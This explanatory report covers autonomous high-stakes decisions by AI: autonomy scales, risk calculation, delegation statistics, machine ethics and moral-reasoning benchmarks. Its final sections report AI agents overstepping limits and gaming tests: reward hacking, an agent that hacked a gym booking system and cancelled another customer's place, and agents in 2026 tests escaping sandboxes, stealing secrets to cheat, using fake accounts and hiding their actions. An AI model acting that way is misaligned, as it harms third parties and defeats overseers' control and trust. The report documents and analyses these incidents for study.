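# Risks of letting machines make high-stakes decisions, and how researchers frame and assess them

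## What counts as an autonomous decision with high stakes

A machine makes an autonomous decision when its software chooses an action and carries it out without a person approving that particular choice. Banks let software block payments, and trading firms let it buy and sell securities. Software also drives cars, selects targets for some weapons and, in a pilot programme in Utah, issues some prescriptions. The danger depends on how much the software does without a person and how much harm a wrong choice can do. Autonomy and stakes need separate definitions because either can be high when the other is low. A program that sorts holiday photographs may work entirely alone and endanger nobody. Software may also contribute to a death when it only advises a surgeon.

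### Decisions, recommendations and fixed automation

In this report, an autonomous decision is a choice that a system makes and carries out without a person approving it beforehand. It differs from a recommendation because the system also carries it out. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would happen if every person involved did nothing. A recommendation would have no effect, while a decision would still stop the payment or put the trade through.

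Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, show how the same software error can have different consequences depending on what happens next. In their example, a security service uses an image-recognition program to flag threats, and the program wrongly flags an unarmed person. An officer looks at the footage, sees no weapon, and takes no further action. If the program were part of an autonomous weapon, the same error could lead to an attack.

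The EU's AI Act lists recommendations and decisions as separate outputs of an AI system, according to the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Canada's federal rules put less weight on this distinction. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rules apply to a system that makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning any decision that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.

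A randomised trial suggests why a regulator might want the wider scope. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), researchers at the company, which makes the AI model Claude, asked 50 professional analysts to carry out a realistic statistical analysis using its programming agent, Claude Code. (An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments.) The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. Because the agent's preference was random, it is hard to explain so high a figure by analysts and agent independently reaching the same view. Formally, the agent only advised, and the definition above still counts such advice as a recommendation because anyone can check who makes the final decision, whereas measuring influence takes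 an experiment.

A thermostat fails the definition for another reason. It switches a boiler on and off without anyone's approval, but the householder made the choice by setting the dial to 20 degrees. Anyone who knows the rule and the room temperature can predict what the thermostat will do. The AI Act distinguishes AI systems from other software by whether the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". A fraud detector trained on millions of past payments applies a rule that nobody wrote and that, in a large model, neither users nor developers can fully trace. Some systems are harder to classify, since a hand-written rule book with thousands of clauses can surprise the people who wrote it as much as a trained model can. For those cases, it is probably more useful to ask whether any person chose the outcome, or could have foreseen it, than to argue over the label.

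Some philosophers, including Wood and Rebera, argue that machines cannot "decide", "choose" or "act", because only agents do these things; machines "execute processes" in line with their programming or construction. A phrase like "the algorithm refused the loan" also leaves out the people who built the algorithm and the bank that installed it. But without a word like "decision", it is awkward to state the difference between a program that flags a payment and one that blocks it. Here, "decision" therefore means the point in a process at which one of several possible outcomes becomes the actual one, and it implies nothing about understanding, intention or blame. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, similarly stretch "intention" to cover any impetus for action, so that it fits software as well as people.

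### Where the person stands

Engineers describe human involvement by a person's position relative to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, selects an action and performs it. A person in the loop approves each decision. Claude Code works this way by default, asking the user before each action. A person on the loop watches and can intervene, as when the same user switches on automatic approval, follows the agent's work on the screen and stops it when it goes wrong. When the person is out of the loop, nobody approves individual decisions or can intervene in them. The usual example is high-frequency trading, where someone may be watching the screen but no human is fast enough to stop an individual trade. By the definition above, only having a person in the loop rules out autonomous decisions.

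Researchers have long used finer scales than these three positions. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operating undersea vehicles, and the car industry has its own levels for driving automation. Feng and colleagues propose five levels for AI agents, each named after the role left to the user. They illustrate all five with the same agent, which a user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy.

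| Level | Role of the user | How the work on the request proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on demand |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks; the user can take over the agent's share at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, asks the user for preferences and expertise, and revises after comments |
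| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and stops only at obstacles such as a login page, or before actions the user has listed |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report; the user can read a log of its activity or shut it off, and nothing else |

At the fourth level, the user is in the loop for the listed actions but may be out of it for all others, so the user's role has to be judged for each decision rather than for the whole system. Feng and colleagues argue more broadly that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a simple one run unattended. They recommend the first level for high-stakes work that demands expertise, and the fourth for tasks with many small, low-stakes decisions.

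Other scales measure different things. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, grade systems from 0 to 4 by the powers they hold, and the top level is for systems that can acquire resources, create further agents or change their own deployment. The top levels of such scales are partly hypothetical, since fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of these classifications. But an agent can make autonomous decisions without being fully autonomous. A level 4 agent makes one whenever it acts without asking first.

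### Stakes and risk

The stakes of a decision depend most obviously on severity, since a wrong dose of medicine is worse than a late parcel. They also depend on whether anyone can undo the result, how many people it reaches, and whether those people can appeal, meaning that they can find out about the decision, contest it and have it corrected by someone with the power to do so. These features interact, because an appeal is worth little if it comes too late to undo the result. If a lender reverses a loan refusal on review after a week, the applicant has lost only that week, unless another buyer has bought the house in the meantime.

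Canada's government uses its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* to grade its own automation projects on a scale of this kind. The scale has four impact levels, and a project's level determines which safeguards the department must adopt. The assessment covers effects on rights, health or well-being, economic interests and ecosystems, including how long the effects last and whether they are reversible. An earlier version of the tool described decisions with little or no impact as "reversible and brief" and those with a very high impact as "irreversible and perpetual".

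A decision is high-stakes if an error can cause death or the loss of liberty, livelihood or large sums of money, or if nobody can undo the decision. The similar European list of "serious incidents" covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment.

The stakes of a decision depend on its setting, so they are hard to measure from the software alone. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) tried to estimate them for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. He sorted 177,436 publicly available tools for AI agents by the occupation each one supports, then took the stakes from a US survey of workers about how much their decisions affect other people, or their employer's reputation or finances. Most tools that let an agent act on the world had mid-range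 stakes, and finance had more high-stakes tools than the overall pattern would predict. Stein acknowledges a weakness in the method, which is that a high-stakes occupation can use low-stakes tools. The medical tools, for instance, processed images but did not authorise prescriptions.

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and the simplest way to combine them is to multiply. Suppose a bank's software screens a million payments a day and wrongly blocks one in 10,000. It is right 99.99% of the time but still blocks 100 legitimate payments a day. If each mistake costs the customer $50, the expected loss is 0.0001 × $50, or half a cent per payment and $5,000 a day. Suppose the software also has a second fault that occurs once in a million payments and lets a $500,000 theft through. This fault is a hundred times rarer, but the expected loss is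 0.000001 × $500,000, or 50 cents per payment and $500,000 a day. A trial run of 10,000 payments would have about a 1% chance of revealing it.

Large numbers of errors count against a machine only if automation increases the number of decisions or the errors happen together. Clerks who wrongly blocked one payment in 1,000, for example, would do worse than the software on the first fault. Stein notes that many agents run on the same underlying model, so one bad update could make all of them fail at once. Multiplying the number of errors by the loss from each treats 10,000 losses of $50 as equal to a single loss of $500,000. That may be tolerable for money, but few people would accept it for deaths, which is a reason to track severity and reversibility separately from the total.

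### Two fields of research

Machine ethicists begin by asking whether and how people can build machines that act on moral considerations. Mitchell Waldrop coined the term "machine ethics" in a 1987 article, which argued that intelligent machines will embody values and purposes whether or not their programmers intend it. Researchers first met to discuss the subject at a symposium in 2005. If a system stops a welfare payment because the claimant missed a deadline while in hospital, it has applied its rule correctly, but a machine ethicist would want to know whether it could have recognised that the hospital stay mattered.

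AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems from causing serious unintended harm. In the same welfare system, they would look for a fault that could cut off thousands of eligible people overnight, even if it raised no subtle moral question. Stein sorts the risks of AI agents into three groups. Misuse comes from malicious people, who have already manipulated agents into handing over cryptocurrency. Mistakes and misalignment cover agents that err or pursue something other than what their users intended; agents in real use have deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. Stein argues that the model determines how prone such an agent is to misbehave, while its tools determine whether the misbehaviour can do damage. Structural risks come from many agents acting at once, and Stein describes them as mostly theoretical so far.

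### How far delegation has gone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, is the most detailed public measurement of how much people hand over to agents. The company took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, each a single action by an agent, from the interface customers use to build their own products on Claude. Claude labelled every call. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That small share still amounts to about 8,000 actions in the sample. Irreversible actions with no person involved matter most, but these two percentages don't show how common they are.

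Human involvement fell as tasks became more complex, from 87% for the simplest, such as editing a line of code, to 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic offers two explanations: approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who allow agents more freedom.

The second explanation draws on data from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, it was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. (A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in, or, in the terms above, from being in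 the loop to being on it. That is plausible, though the company acknowledges that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks, which would need more correction anyway. The interruptions show that someone was watching those turns, but not whether anyone was watching the other 91%.

These habits also complicate the idea that autonomy is a design choice. Every user starts with the same default, and many switch away from it. Anthropic concludes that autonomy results from the model, the user and the product together, so tests before release cannot fully predict it. Feng and colleagues could fairly reply that a designer chose to include the automatic-approval switch.

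The study is limited to one provider, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls. Claude assigned the labels, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Where they could validate the labels, Claude had sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its figures for involvement as upper bounds. The labels can also miss human involvement, because a customer may review an agent's work at a later stage that Anthropic cannot see. Some of the riskiest calls were probably security tests rather than real actions. The researchers also saw each call from the customer interface in isolation, so a series of edits that each look minor and reversible could take down a company's website and still be labeled as minor edits.

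Other evidence points, on the whole, towards more delegation. Stein found that tools for acting, as opposed to reading or analysing, grew from 27% of agent-tool downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads are only a proxy for use, and may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The number of public tool packages that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Help Net Security, October 2026) described a survey of 1,100 IT and security managers. In the survey, 70% said they now let AI take decisions and actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, and only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

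One survey found a change in the opposite direction. In *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, Plumb (2026) reported that 56% of organisations in August 2026 let agents change live software with only automated checks, or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. The 19-point fall in a month may reflect differences in who answered as much as any change of policy. The two surveys are also compatible, since a company can hand over many small approvals during a year and still grow warier about letting agents change its live systems.

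## Building moral judgement into machines

Nobody has written down every exception a decent official would make, such as restoring a welfare payment to a claimant who missed a deadline while in hospital. Engineers who want software to make the same exceptions therefore need a way to give it that judgement without listing them all. Some philosophers think they should not try. Even if the engineers succeed, someone has to choose whose moral views the software will follow.

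### Four kinds of ethical agent

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor sorted machines by the role ethics plays in their behaviour. An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose actions help or harm people, whether or not anyone intended this. Moor's example is a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* does the right thing because of its design, usually through safety or security features. For example, a cash machine pays out the correct amount, although nothing in its program represents honesty.

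An *explicit ethical agent* can identify what matters morally in many kinds of situations, work out what to do, and find a reasonable answer when principles conflict. Moor had to take his example from fiction, using the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act. A *full ethical agent* can do all this and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality, meaning thoughts that are about something. Normal adults are the standard example.

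Moor wanted researchers to aim for explicit agents. Full agents, which have consciousness and free will, might never exist, and he doubted that ethics required them, because a chess program plays well without either. He thought the most serious obstacle was that the computers of his day lacked common sense. Language models have removed much of that obstacle, since they can explain in detail why a hospital stay might excuse a missed deadline.

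In an earlier article, *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), Moor conceded that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree. The difference still matters for the welfare system. If its designers add a rule that excuses hospital patients, they have made the moral choice in advance, and the software is an implicit agent. An explicit agent would have to recognise that a bereavement, which no designer listed, can excuse a late form for similar reasons. Such an agent could be fairer to claimants whom the designers forgot, but the designers would find its decisions harder to predict.

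### How engineers build moral behaviour in

The most direct method is to write the principles into the program. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, give the example of a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane when it cannot avoid a crash, and swerves towards the smaller group because it is programmed to maximise total happiness. Anyone can inspect such a rule and predict what the car will do. But following a rule literally can produce results that its writers never intended. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Moor points out that a robot following this law might have to roam the world preventing accidents, or obstruct its owner's plans because most plans carry some risk. Engineers can add exceptions only for the cases they think of.

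A machine can instead learn from examples. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a language model called Delphi on people's judgements about short descriptions of situations. They argued that scientists are in no position to decide which moral theory a machine should follow, and that a large, careful collection of ordinary people's judgements avoids the need to choose one. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to their work, objected that Delphi's builders had taken a moral position after all, because Delphi uses those judgements to tell users what is right in new cases, while a survey only reports what people think. The examples may also contain bad judgements. If welfare officials used to disbelieve one group of claimants, software trained on their files would probably mark that group's claims as doubtful too.

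Hybrid systems combine fixed principles with learning. The roboticist Ronald Arkin's design for autonomous weapons, which Formosa and Ryan describe, codes the rules of war as constraints. Another component can tighten those constraints based on the results of an action, but cannot loosen them. Susan and Michael Anderson, who work on medical ethics, combined a list of duties with experts' judgements about particular cases. Their system EthEl weighs the harm of a missed dose against the patient's right to refuse it. Hybrids have worked only within narrow fields. They also depend on getting the facts right, because a rule against attacking civilians does not protect a civilian whom the software mistakes for a soldier.

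Developers of current language models also combine principles with examples, though they do not write the principles into the program as rules. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced part of this human work with a written list of principles. The model drafted an answer, criticised it against one of the principles, and rewrote it. The researchers then trained the model on the rewritten answers. Later, a model used the principles to judge which of two answers was less harmful, and its choices guided further training.

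Such a list of principles is in ordinary language, so outsiders can read and criticise it, and a model can apply it to situations its writers did not foresee. But a principle of avoiding harm does not settle whether withholding a payment does more harm than paying a fraudulent claim. The model that judges the answers may also share the blind spots of the model being trained. People cannot tell from the principles how reliably the trained model follows them, so researchers have to test its behaviour.

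### Tests of moral reasoning in language models

A model may reach the right answer for a bad reason. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in 2026, Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance from moral competence. Moral performance is the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, while moral competence also requires basing them on morally relevant considerations. For example, a welfare system might correctly restore a payment, but only because the claimant's letter was polite. It could then wrongly refuse someone whose letter was blunt. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar likewise argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations may miss the reasoning skills that real decisions need.

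In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) graded language models on their moral reasoning instead of their verdicts. In about three-fifths of the 1,000 dilemmas they collected, the model advises a person. In the rest it must act on its own, for example as a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about these cases, each weighted from −3 (critically damaging) to +3 (critically important). Another language model checked the reasoning against each criterion.

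The researchers tested 14 models from 2025 on half of the dilemmas. On average, the models satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful or illegal advice, but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against one another. Their scores barely correlated with their results in mathematics or coding. Smaller models sometimes beat larger ones from the same company, possibly because they wrote out longer reasoning, which gave the marker more to credit. The models scored about 65% when told to reason as a follower of Kant or Bentham would, but 58% when told to use Aristotle's virtue ethics.

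The low scores look less damning when compared with those of philosophers. To check their criteria, Chiu and colleagues asked experts to write high-quality analyses of about 500 words on 30 of the dilemmas. These scored 0.53 on average, out of a possible 1. A different group of experts argued for the opposite conclusions and scored 0.55. The criteria therefore seem fair to both sides of a dilemma, but even a good short answer by a human expert falls well short of a perfect score.

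Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the MoReBench test caused much of the models' apparent failure. They asked models to write the scoring criteria, as the philosophers had done. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.6's lists covered 89% of what the human lists contained, while its ordinary answers to the same dilemmas had scored 70.9%. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the human criteria were too specific under MoReBench's own instructions. When two models rewrote those criteria in more general terms, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

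Zhu and Lazar's reanalysis is good evidence that models notice the obvious moral considerations, but weaker evidence that they weigh them well. A small and much weaker model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, covered 86% of the human lists, although its ordinary answers scored only 53.5%. A test that barely separates that model from Claude Opus 4.6 is probably measuring how many considerations a model can list. The rewritten criteria were also more general, which made them easier to meet, and the two models that rewrote them, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were among those graded. Zhu and Lazar accept that their method cannot establish whether a model's final recommendation follows from its reasoning.

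Tests like these also spare the model from having to work out which facts matter. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticise the field's reliance on such prepackaged scenarios in *Discerning What Matters*. In a real welfare file, the hospital stay might be one line on page nine, and noticing it would be the hard part.

Irrelevant material can also change a model's judgement. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw and colleagues (2026) added distractions to moral questions from a set of 60 irrelevant texts and images. The models' judgements shifted by more than 30% in some conditions, and unpleasant distractions were especially likely to push them towards immoral answers. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reviews earlier research in which models sometimes changed their judgement when researchers merely reworded the question. People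 are inconsistent too, and their moods affect their verdicts, but one official's mood affects only the cases that official handles. An unfortunate phrase in a standard form could tilt the software's judgement of every claimant who fills it in.

### The argument over whether to build them

The case for machine ethics rests on three premises. First, machines will increasingly face morally important choices when no person can make the choice for them. Second, without moral guidance they will sometimes choose badly and cause people harm that guidance would have prevented. Third, engineers can build in guidance that is good enough to help. If all three are true, engineers have a strong reason to build it in.

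van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, dispute each premise. They distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role in it. A therapy dog in a care home could hurt a resident, but its handlers train it to be safe and do not expect it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls, alerts the operator to signs of a heart attack and leaves the decision to the operator. On this view, machines can enter hospitals and armies in large numbers without ever having to make a moral choice.

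Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply to the second premise that ordinary engineering, such as guards on lawnmowers and sensors on lift doors, already prevents harm. If a machine is too complex to predict, its owners can restrict where it operates. The Go-playing program AlphaGo made moves its designers could not foresee, but the worst it could do was lose a game. They also object to the word "moral" because it encourages users to think the machine cares about them.

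They doubt the third premise because judging whether a machine reasons well about morality requires a standard of good moral reasoning, and philosophers have not agreed on one. Consistency, which advocates often praise in machines, is a benefit only if the machine is consistently right.

Formosa and Ryan argue that safety is sometimes not enough. A robot that is merely safe will not harm anyone, but it also will not rescue someone from a river. A triage system cannot use safety to decide which of two patients should get the last dose of a drug, since either would be safer with it. Safety can also conflict with other values, as when a competent patient refuses medicine. They add that people have to act despite moral disagreement every day, and that a car about to crash must do the same.

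This reply shows that safety is not always sufficient, but it does not show that machines need to do the moral reasoning themselves. A hospital's ethics committee could decide in advance who gets the last dose, and engineers could code its decision as a rule. In Moor's terms, the machine would be an implicit agent. The case for explicit agents is strongest where situations vary too much for anyone to write the rules beforehand and develop too quickly for a person to step in. Road emergencies may meet both conditions. Welfare claims vary just as much, but most can wait for an official to decide them.

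van Wynsberghe and Robbins also reject several further reasons for building moral machines. Some advocates hope that such machines would refuse immoral orders. A car that will not start for a drunk driver seems to be a good example, until the driver is a woman trying to escape a violent partner. Others expect moral machines to win public trust. But they also say that machines need moral judgement because nobody can predict what they will do, and unpredictability is an odd basis for trust. A further hope is that the attempt to program ethics would teach people about human morality. van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt it, because emotion and circumstance shape people's moral judgements far more than ethical theories do.

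"Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents" (2019) concludes with a call for a moratorium on selling robots that are claimed to have ethical reasoning skills. The proposal would be harder to apply now, because a general-purpose language model will reason about a moral question if a user asks, even if its maker never advertises that ability.

Cave, Nyrup, Vold and Weller, in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2019), took a more sympathetic view. They found two good motives for the field: it might make machines behave better, and it might improve people's moral conduct. They also identified four risks.

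- **Failure or corruption.** A moral machine could malfunction, or someone could turn it into an immoral one. A system that can work out how to spare people has much of what it needs to work out how to hurt them. Capable systems without moral guidance are open to abuse as well, so this risk counts against machine ethics only if the guidance makes abuse easier.
- **Loss of other value systems.** Machines that carry one set of values could push others aside, especially if a few companies supply most of the world. Developers could let users or local regulators adjust the values, but somebody would still have to set limits on the adjustments.
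- **Machines that matter morally.** Engineers might create beings with interests of their own, which people would then have a duty to respect. Formosa and Ryan reply that an explicit agent without consciousness would probably have no such claim. If conscious machines did exist, they add, people would have reason to treat them well, just as they do with children. That reply is less helpful if nobody can tell whether a machine is conscious.
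- **Weaker human judgement.** People who hand over moral decisions may get worse at making them. Formosa and Ryan accept this as a reason to be careful about which decisions people hand over and how often, but not as a reason to build no moral machines at all. A welfare office could, for instance, keep giving its staff a share of the difficult cases.

### What public preferences can settle

If philosophers cannot agree on which values a machine should have, one option is to ask the public. Awad and colleagues did so in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018). Their website showed visitors scenarios in which a driverless car's brakes had failed and asked them to choose between two outcomes, such as hitting the pedestrians ahead or swerving into a barrier and killing the passengers. The scenarios varied nine features, including the number of people at risk, their age, sex, fitness and social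 status, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The site gathered about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The strength of these preferences varied by country. The preference for the young was much weaker in an eastern group that included Japan and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a southern group of mostly Latin American countries.

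Regulators can use results like these to see where the public broadly agrees and which rules would provoke an outcry. The sample is a weakness, because visitors chose to take part and were not representative of their countries. A more serious problem, which *A Word on Machine Ethics* also raised about Delphi, is that a preference can be common and still be unjust, and even a perfect sample would not fix this. For example, visitors tended to spare people of higher social status, but few would want a car to act on that preference. A regulator who wants to leave it out while keeping the preference for saving more lives needs a moral argument, which the survey cannot provide. The survey also cannot settle whose majority should count when a car crosses a border.

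The Moral Machine's scenarios specified exactly who would die, but a real car can only estimate how likely each outcome is. People who agree about the value of every outcome may still disagree about which risks to take.

### Whose attitude to risk

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) uses the term "moral proxy" for a machine that makes decisions on people's behalf without being responsible for those decisions itself. The *moral proxy problem* is to decide whom the machine represents. It could be the individual who would otherwise have made the decision, such as a driver, or the designers and regulators who decide how thousands of machines will behave.

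Thoma's main example is an automated rescue centre that can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. AI designers usually have the machine pick the option with the highest expected value, calculated in the same way as the expected losses from the bank's payment software. If every life counts equally, the second accident has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 lives, against 1 for the first, so the machine sends the team to the second.

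Many thoughtful people would choose certainty because they dislike risk itself, which Thoma calls "pure" risk aversion and considers neither irrational nor immoral. Economists can explain a similar choice about money without assuming a dislike of risk itself. Someone who prefers a sure £100 to an even chance of £300 may get more benefit from the first £100 than from the next £200. This explanation doesn't apply to lives, because the third person's life is worth as much as the first person's. The example becomes more persuasive if the chance of saving three drops to 34%. The gamble would then save 1.02 lives on average, so the usual approach would still require taking it.

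The picture changes for someone who must set a single policy for many rescues, each independent of the others.

| Number of rescues | Saved by always choosing certainty | Average saved by always gambling (even chance) | Chance that gambling saves fewer (even chance) | Chance that gambling saves fewer (34% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 50% | 66% |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 17% | 54% |
| 100 | 100 | 150 | 0.04% | 46% |

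Over 100 rescues, the gamble does worse only if it succeeds 33 times or fewer, which would happen in fewer than one in 2,000 such series. A regulator who insisted on certainty would be giving up 50 lives on average to avoid that small risk. A machine should therefore choose certainty if it represents one cautious coordinator, and gamble if it represents the regulator. Thoma concludes that designers have to choose which of the two it represents. Saying that the machine represents everyone doesn't help, since it can only send the team to one place.

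Reasonable people disagree about risk, so a government or company that imposes one attitude on everyone is taking sides. Some philosophers therefore want machines to have personal ethics settings. Another reason to defer to users is that they are closer to the harm and may have to live with the memory of it. But designers settle thousands of choices at once, and to respect each user's caution they would have to ignore a death toll they can foresee. Personal settings can also be self-defeating, since every driver might choose a selfish setting for the car even though all of them would prefer everyone to choose a considerate one. Thoma leaves the question open, but warns that siding with designers and regulators would give them control over decisions that individuals used to make.

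A public rescue service can choose between a certain rescue and a gamble by considering which policy the people in danger would prefer. Suppose four people will be in two accidents, one in the first and three in the second, and none of them yet knows which accident they will be in. If the service always chooses the certain rescue, it saves the person in the first accident, so each of the four has a 25% chance of rescue. If it gambles on the second, each has a 75% chance of being in that accident and then a 50% chance of rescue, or 37.5% overall. All four have reason to prefer the gamble, even if the service will face the choice only once. The person who turns out to be alone in the first accident will wish the service had chosen certainty, but it has to adopt its policy before anyone knows who that will be.

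The case for gambling also depends on the machine's probabilities being right. If the true chance of saving three is 30%, the gamble saves only 90 people on average over 100 rescues. Every centre with the same software would make the same mistake, so the errors would not average out, and more rescues would make a loss more certain. Repetition also helps slowly when the odds are close. At 34%, it would take roughly 27,000 rescues to bring the chance of saving fewer people than the certain option down to 1%. A designer whose estimates are that doubtful or that close to break-even has little reason to overrule a cautious coordinator.

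In Thoma's other example, a self-driving car has a 0.3% chance of killing a person stumbling at the roadside if it stays in its lane, and a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car if it changes lanes. Across 100,000 such cases, staying would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200. An owner might still prefer to stay, to rule out killing two people at once. But the person at the roadside would bear most of the risk from that preference and never agreed to the owner's settings. Respect for differing attitudes to risk is a better argument when the risk falls on the person who chose it, as when an investor tells a trading program to be cautious with the investor's own savings.

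## How a single system makes a harmful decision

Even when people agree completely about what a machine should do, they can build one that behaves differently. For example, a bank's software sometimes blocks honest customers' payments, though nobody at the bank wants it to. AI safety researchers call such failures accidents. They have looked for the causes mostly in the system itself: the goal its designers gave it, the conditions it runs in and the number of steps it has to get right.

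### The 2016 list of accidents

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of a real AI system, and sorts accidents by where the design goes wrong. Much of the public debate about AI accidents that year concerned superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. Amodei, Olah and colleagues thought such extreme scenarios encouraged speculation, so they wrote about faults that engineers could already study.

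Their running example was an imaginary robot that cleans offices. Its designers might give it the wrong objective, the quantity it tries to maximise. If they reward only speed, it will knock over a vase in its way. They might also know what they want but find it impractical to check often. For instance, the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones, but it cannot ask the staff about every object. Even if the objective is right, the learning could go wrong. A robot that learns by experiment could put a wet mop in an electrical socket, and one that learned to clean factory floors could ruin an office with harsh chemicals.

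*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeated this list and noted that Hendrycks and colleagues had since widened "safety" to cover monitoring and systemic effects. The 2016 list has no separate entry for small errors that accumulate over a long task. Such errors matter more now that agents carry out long tasks on their own.

### Objectives that leave something out

An objective that covers only one aspect of the world gives no value to anything else. For example, an office robot that maximises only speed will break a vase if doing so saves half a second. The designers can add a penalty for breaking vases, but they cannot list everything in the office that someone might mind losing.

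Amodei and colleagues considered a general penalty for changing the environment. In its simplest form, a robot loses points for any difference between the room now and the room when the robot started. But the robot would then resist changes that people make, such as moving a chair. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. That comparison still needs care because doing nothing can be harmful. For example, a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

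A system can also score well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score, which researchers call reward hacking. A robot that earns its reward when it sees no mess could switch off its camera. If a bank rewarded its payment software only for stopping fraud, the software would score best by blocking every payment. More data or better learning would not help, since the system would only get better at maximising the wrong thing.

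Anadolu, the Turkish news agency, reported that in 2026 an Australian man asked an AI agent to get him into a heavily booked Pilates class. The agent hacked the gym's booking system, booked further ahead than the rules allowed, and cancelled another customer's reservation to move him up the waiting list. A human assistant would have understood that the request did not cover other people's bookings.

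This case differs a little from that of the cleaning robot, because the man made a request in ordinary language instead of writing a formula for the agent to maximise. His request may have left too much unsaid, or the agent's earlier training may have rewarded it for finishing tasks without sufficiently penalising harmful ways of finishing them. Users can address the first problem by wording their requests more carefully, but only the developer can change the training.

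### Agents that left their test environments

Several AI developers found similar behaviour in tests in mid-2026. In July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test exploited a security flaw to escape their sealed-off environment and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. According to Anadolu, OpenAI said the agents had gained access to secret information they could use to cheat on the test. Anthropic reviewed its own tests and disclosed three escapes by its Claude models.

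In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent had used fake accounts resembling those of real people to gain access to a service for attempted cyberattacks, then tried to hide what it had done. The next day, Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached another company's systems during a test.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Anadolu that such systems pursue their goal in a way their operators did not intend. He warned against treating every incident as evidence of "rogue AI". He also suspected the companies' motives, because stories about powerful models attract investment and may influence regulation in the companies' favour. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, replied that the publicity explanation had become harder to believe as similar reports came from other tests.

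Schneier's argument is more convincing, since the UK institute has no model to sell. But he and Thickstun mostly agree about the mechanism. Schneier compares the agents to a genie that grants a wish in a way the wisher did not want, which is close to Thickstun's description.

The incidents are poor evidence of how often agents behave like this in ordinary use. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) point out in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that the tests gave the agents hacking tasks, with safeguards weaker than usual or switched off. The three reliability engineers use incident reports to classify causes but decline to calculate failure rates from them. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many runs passed without incident.

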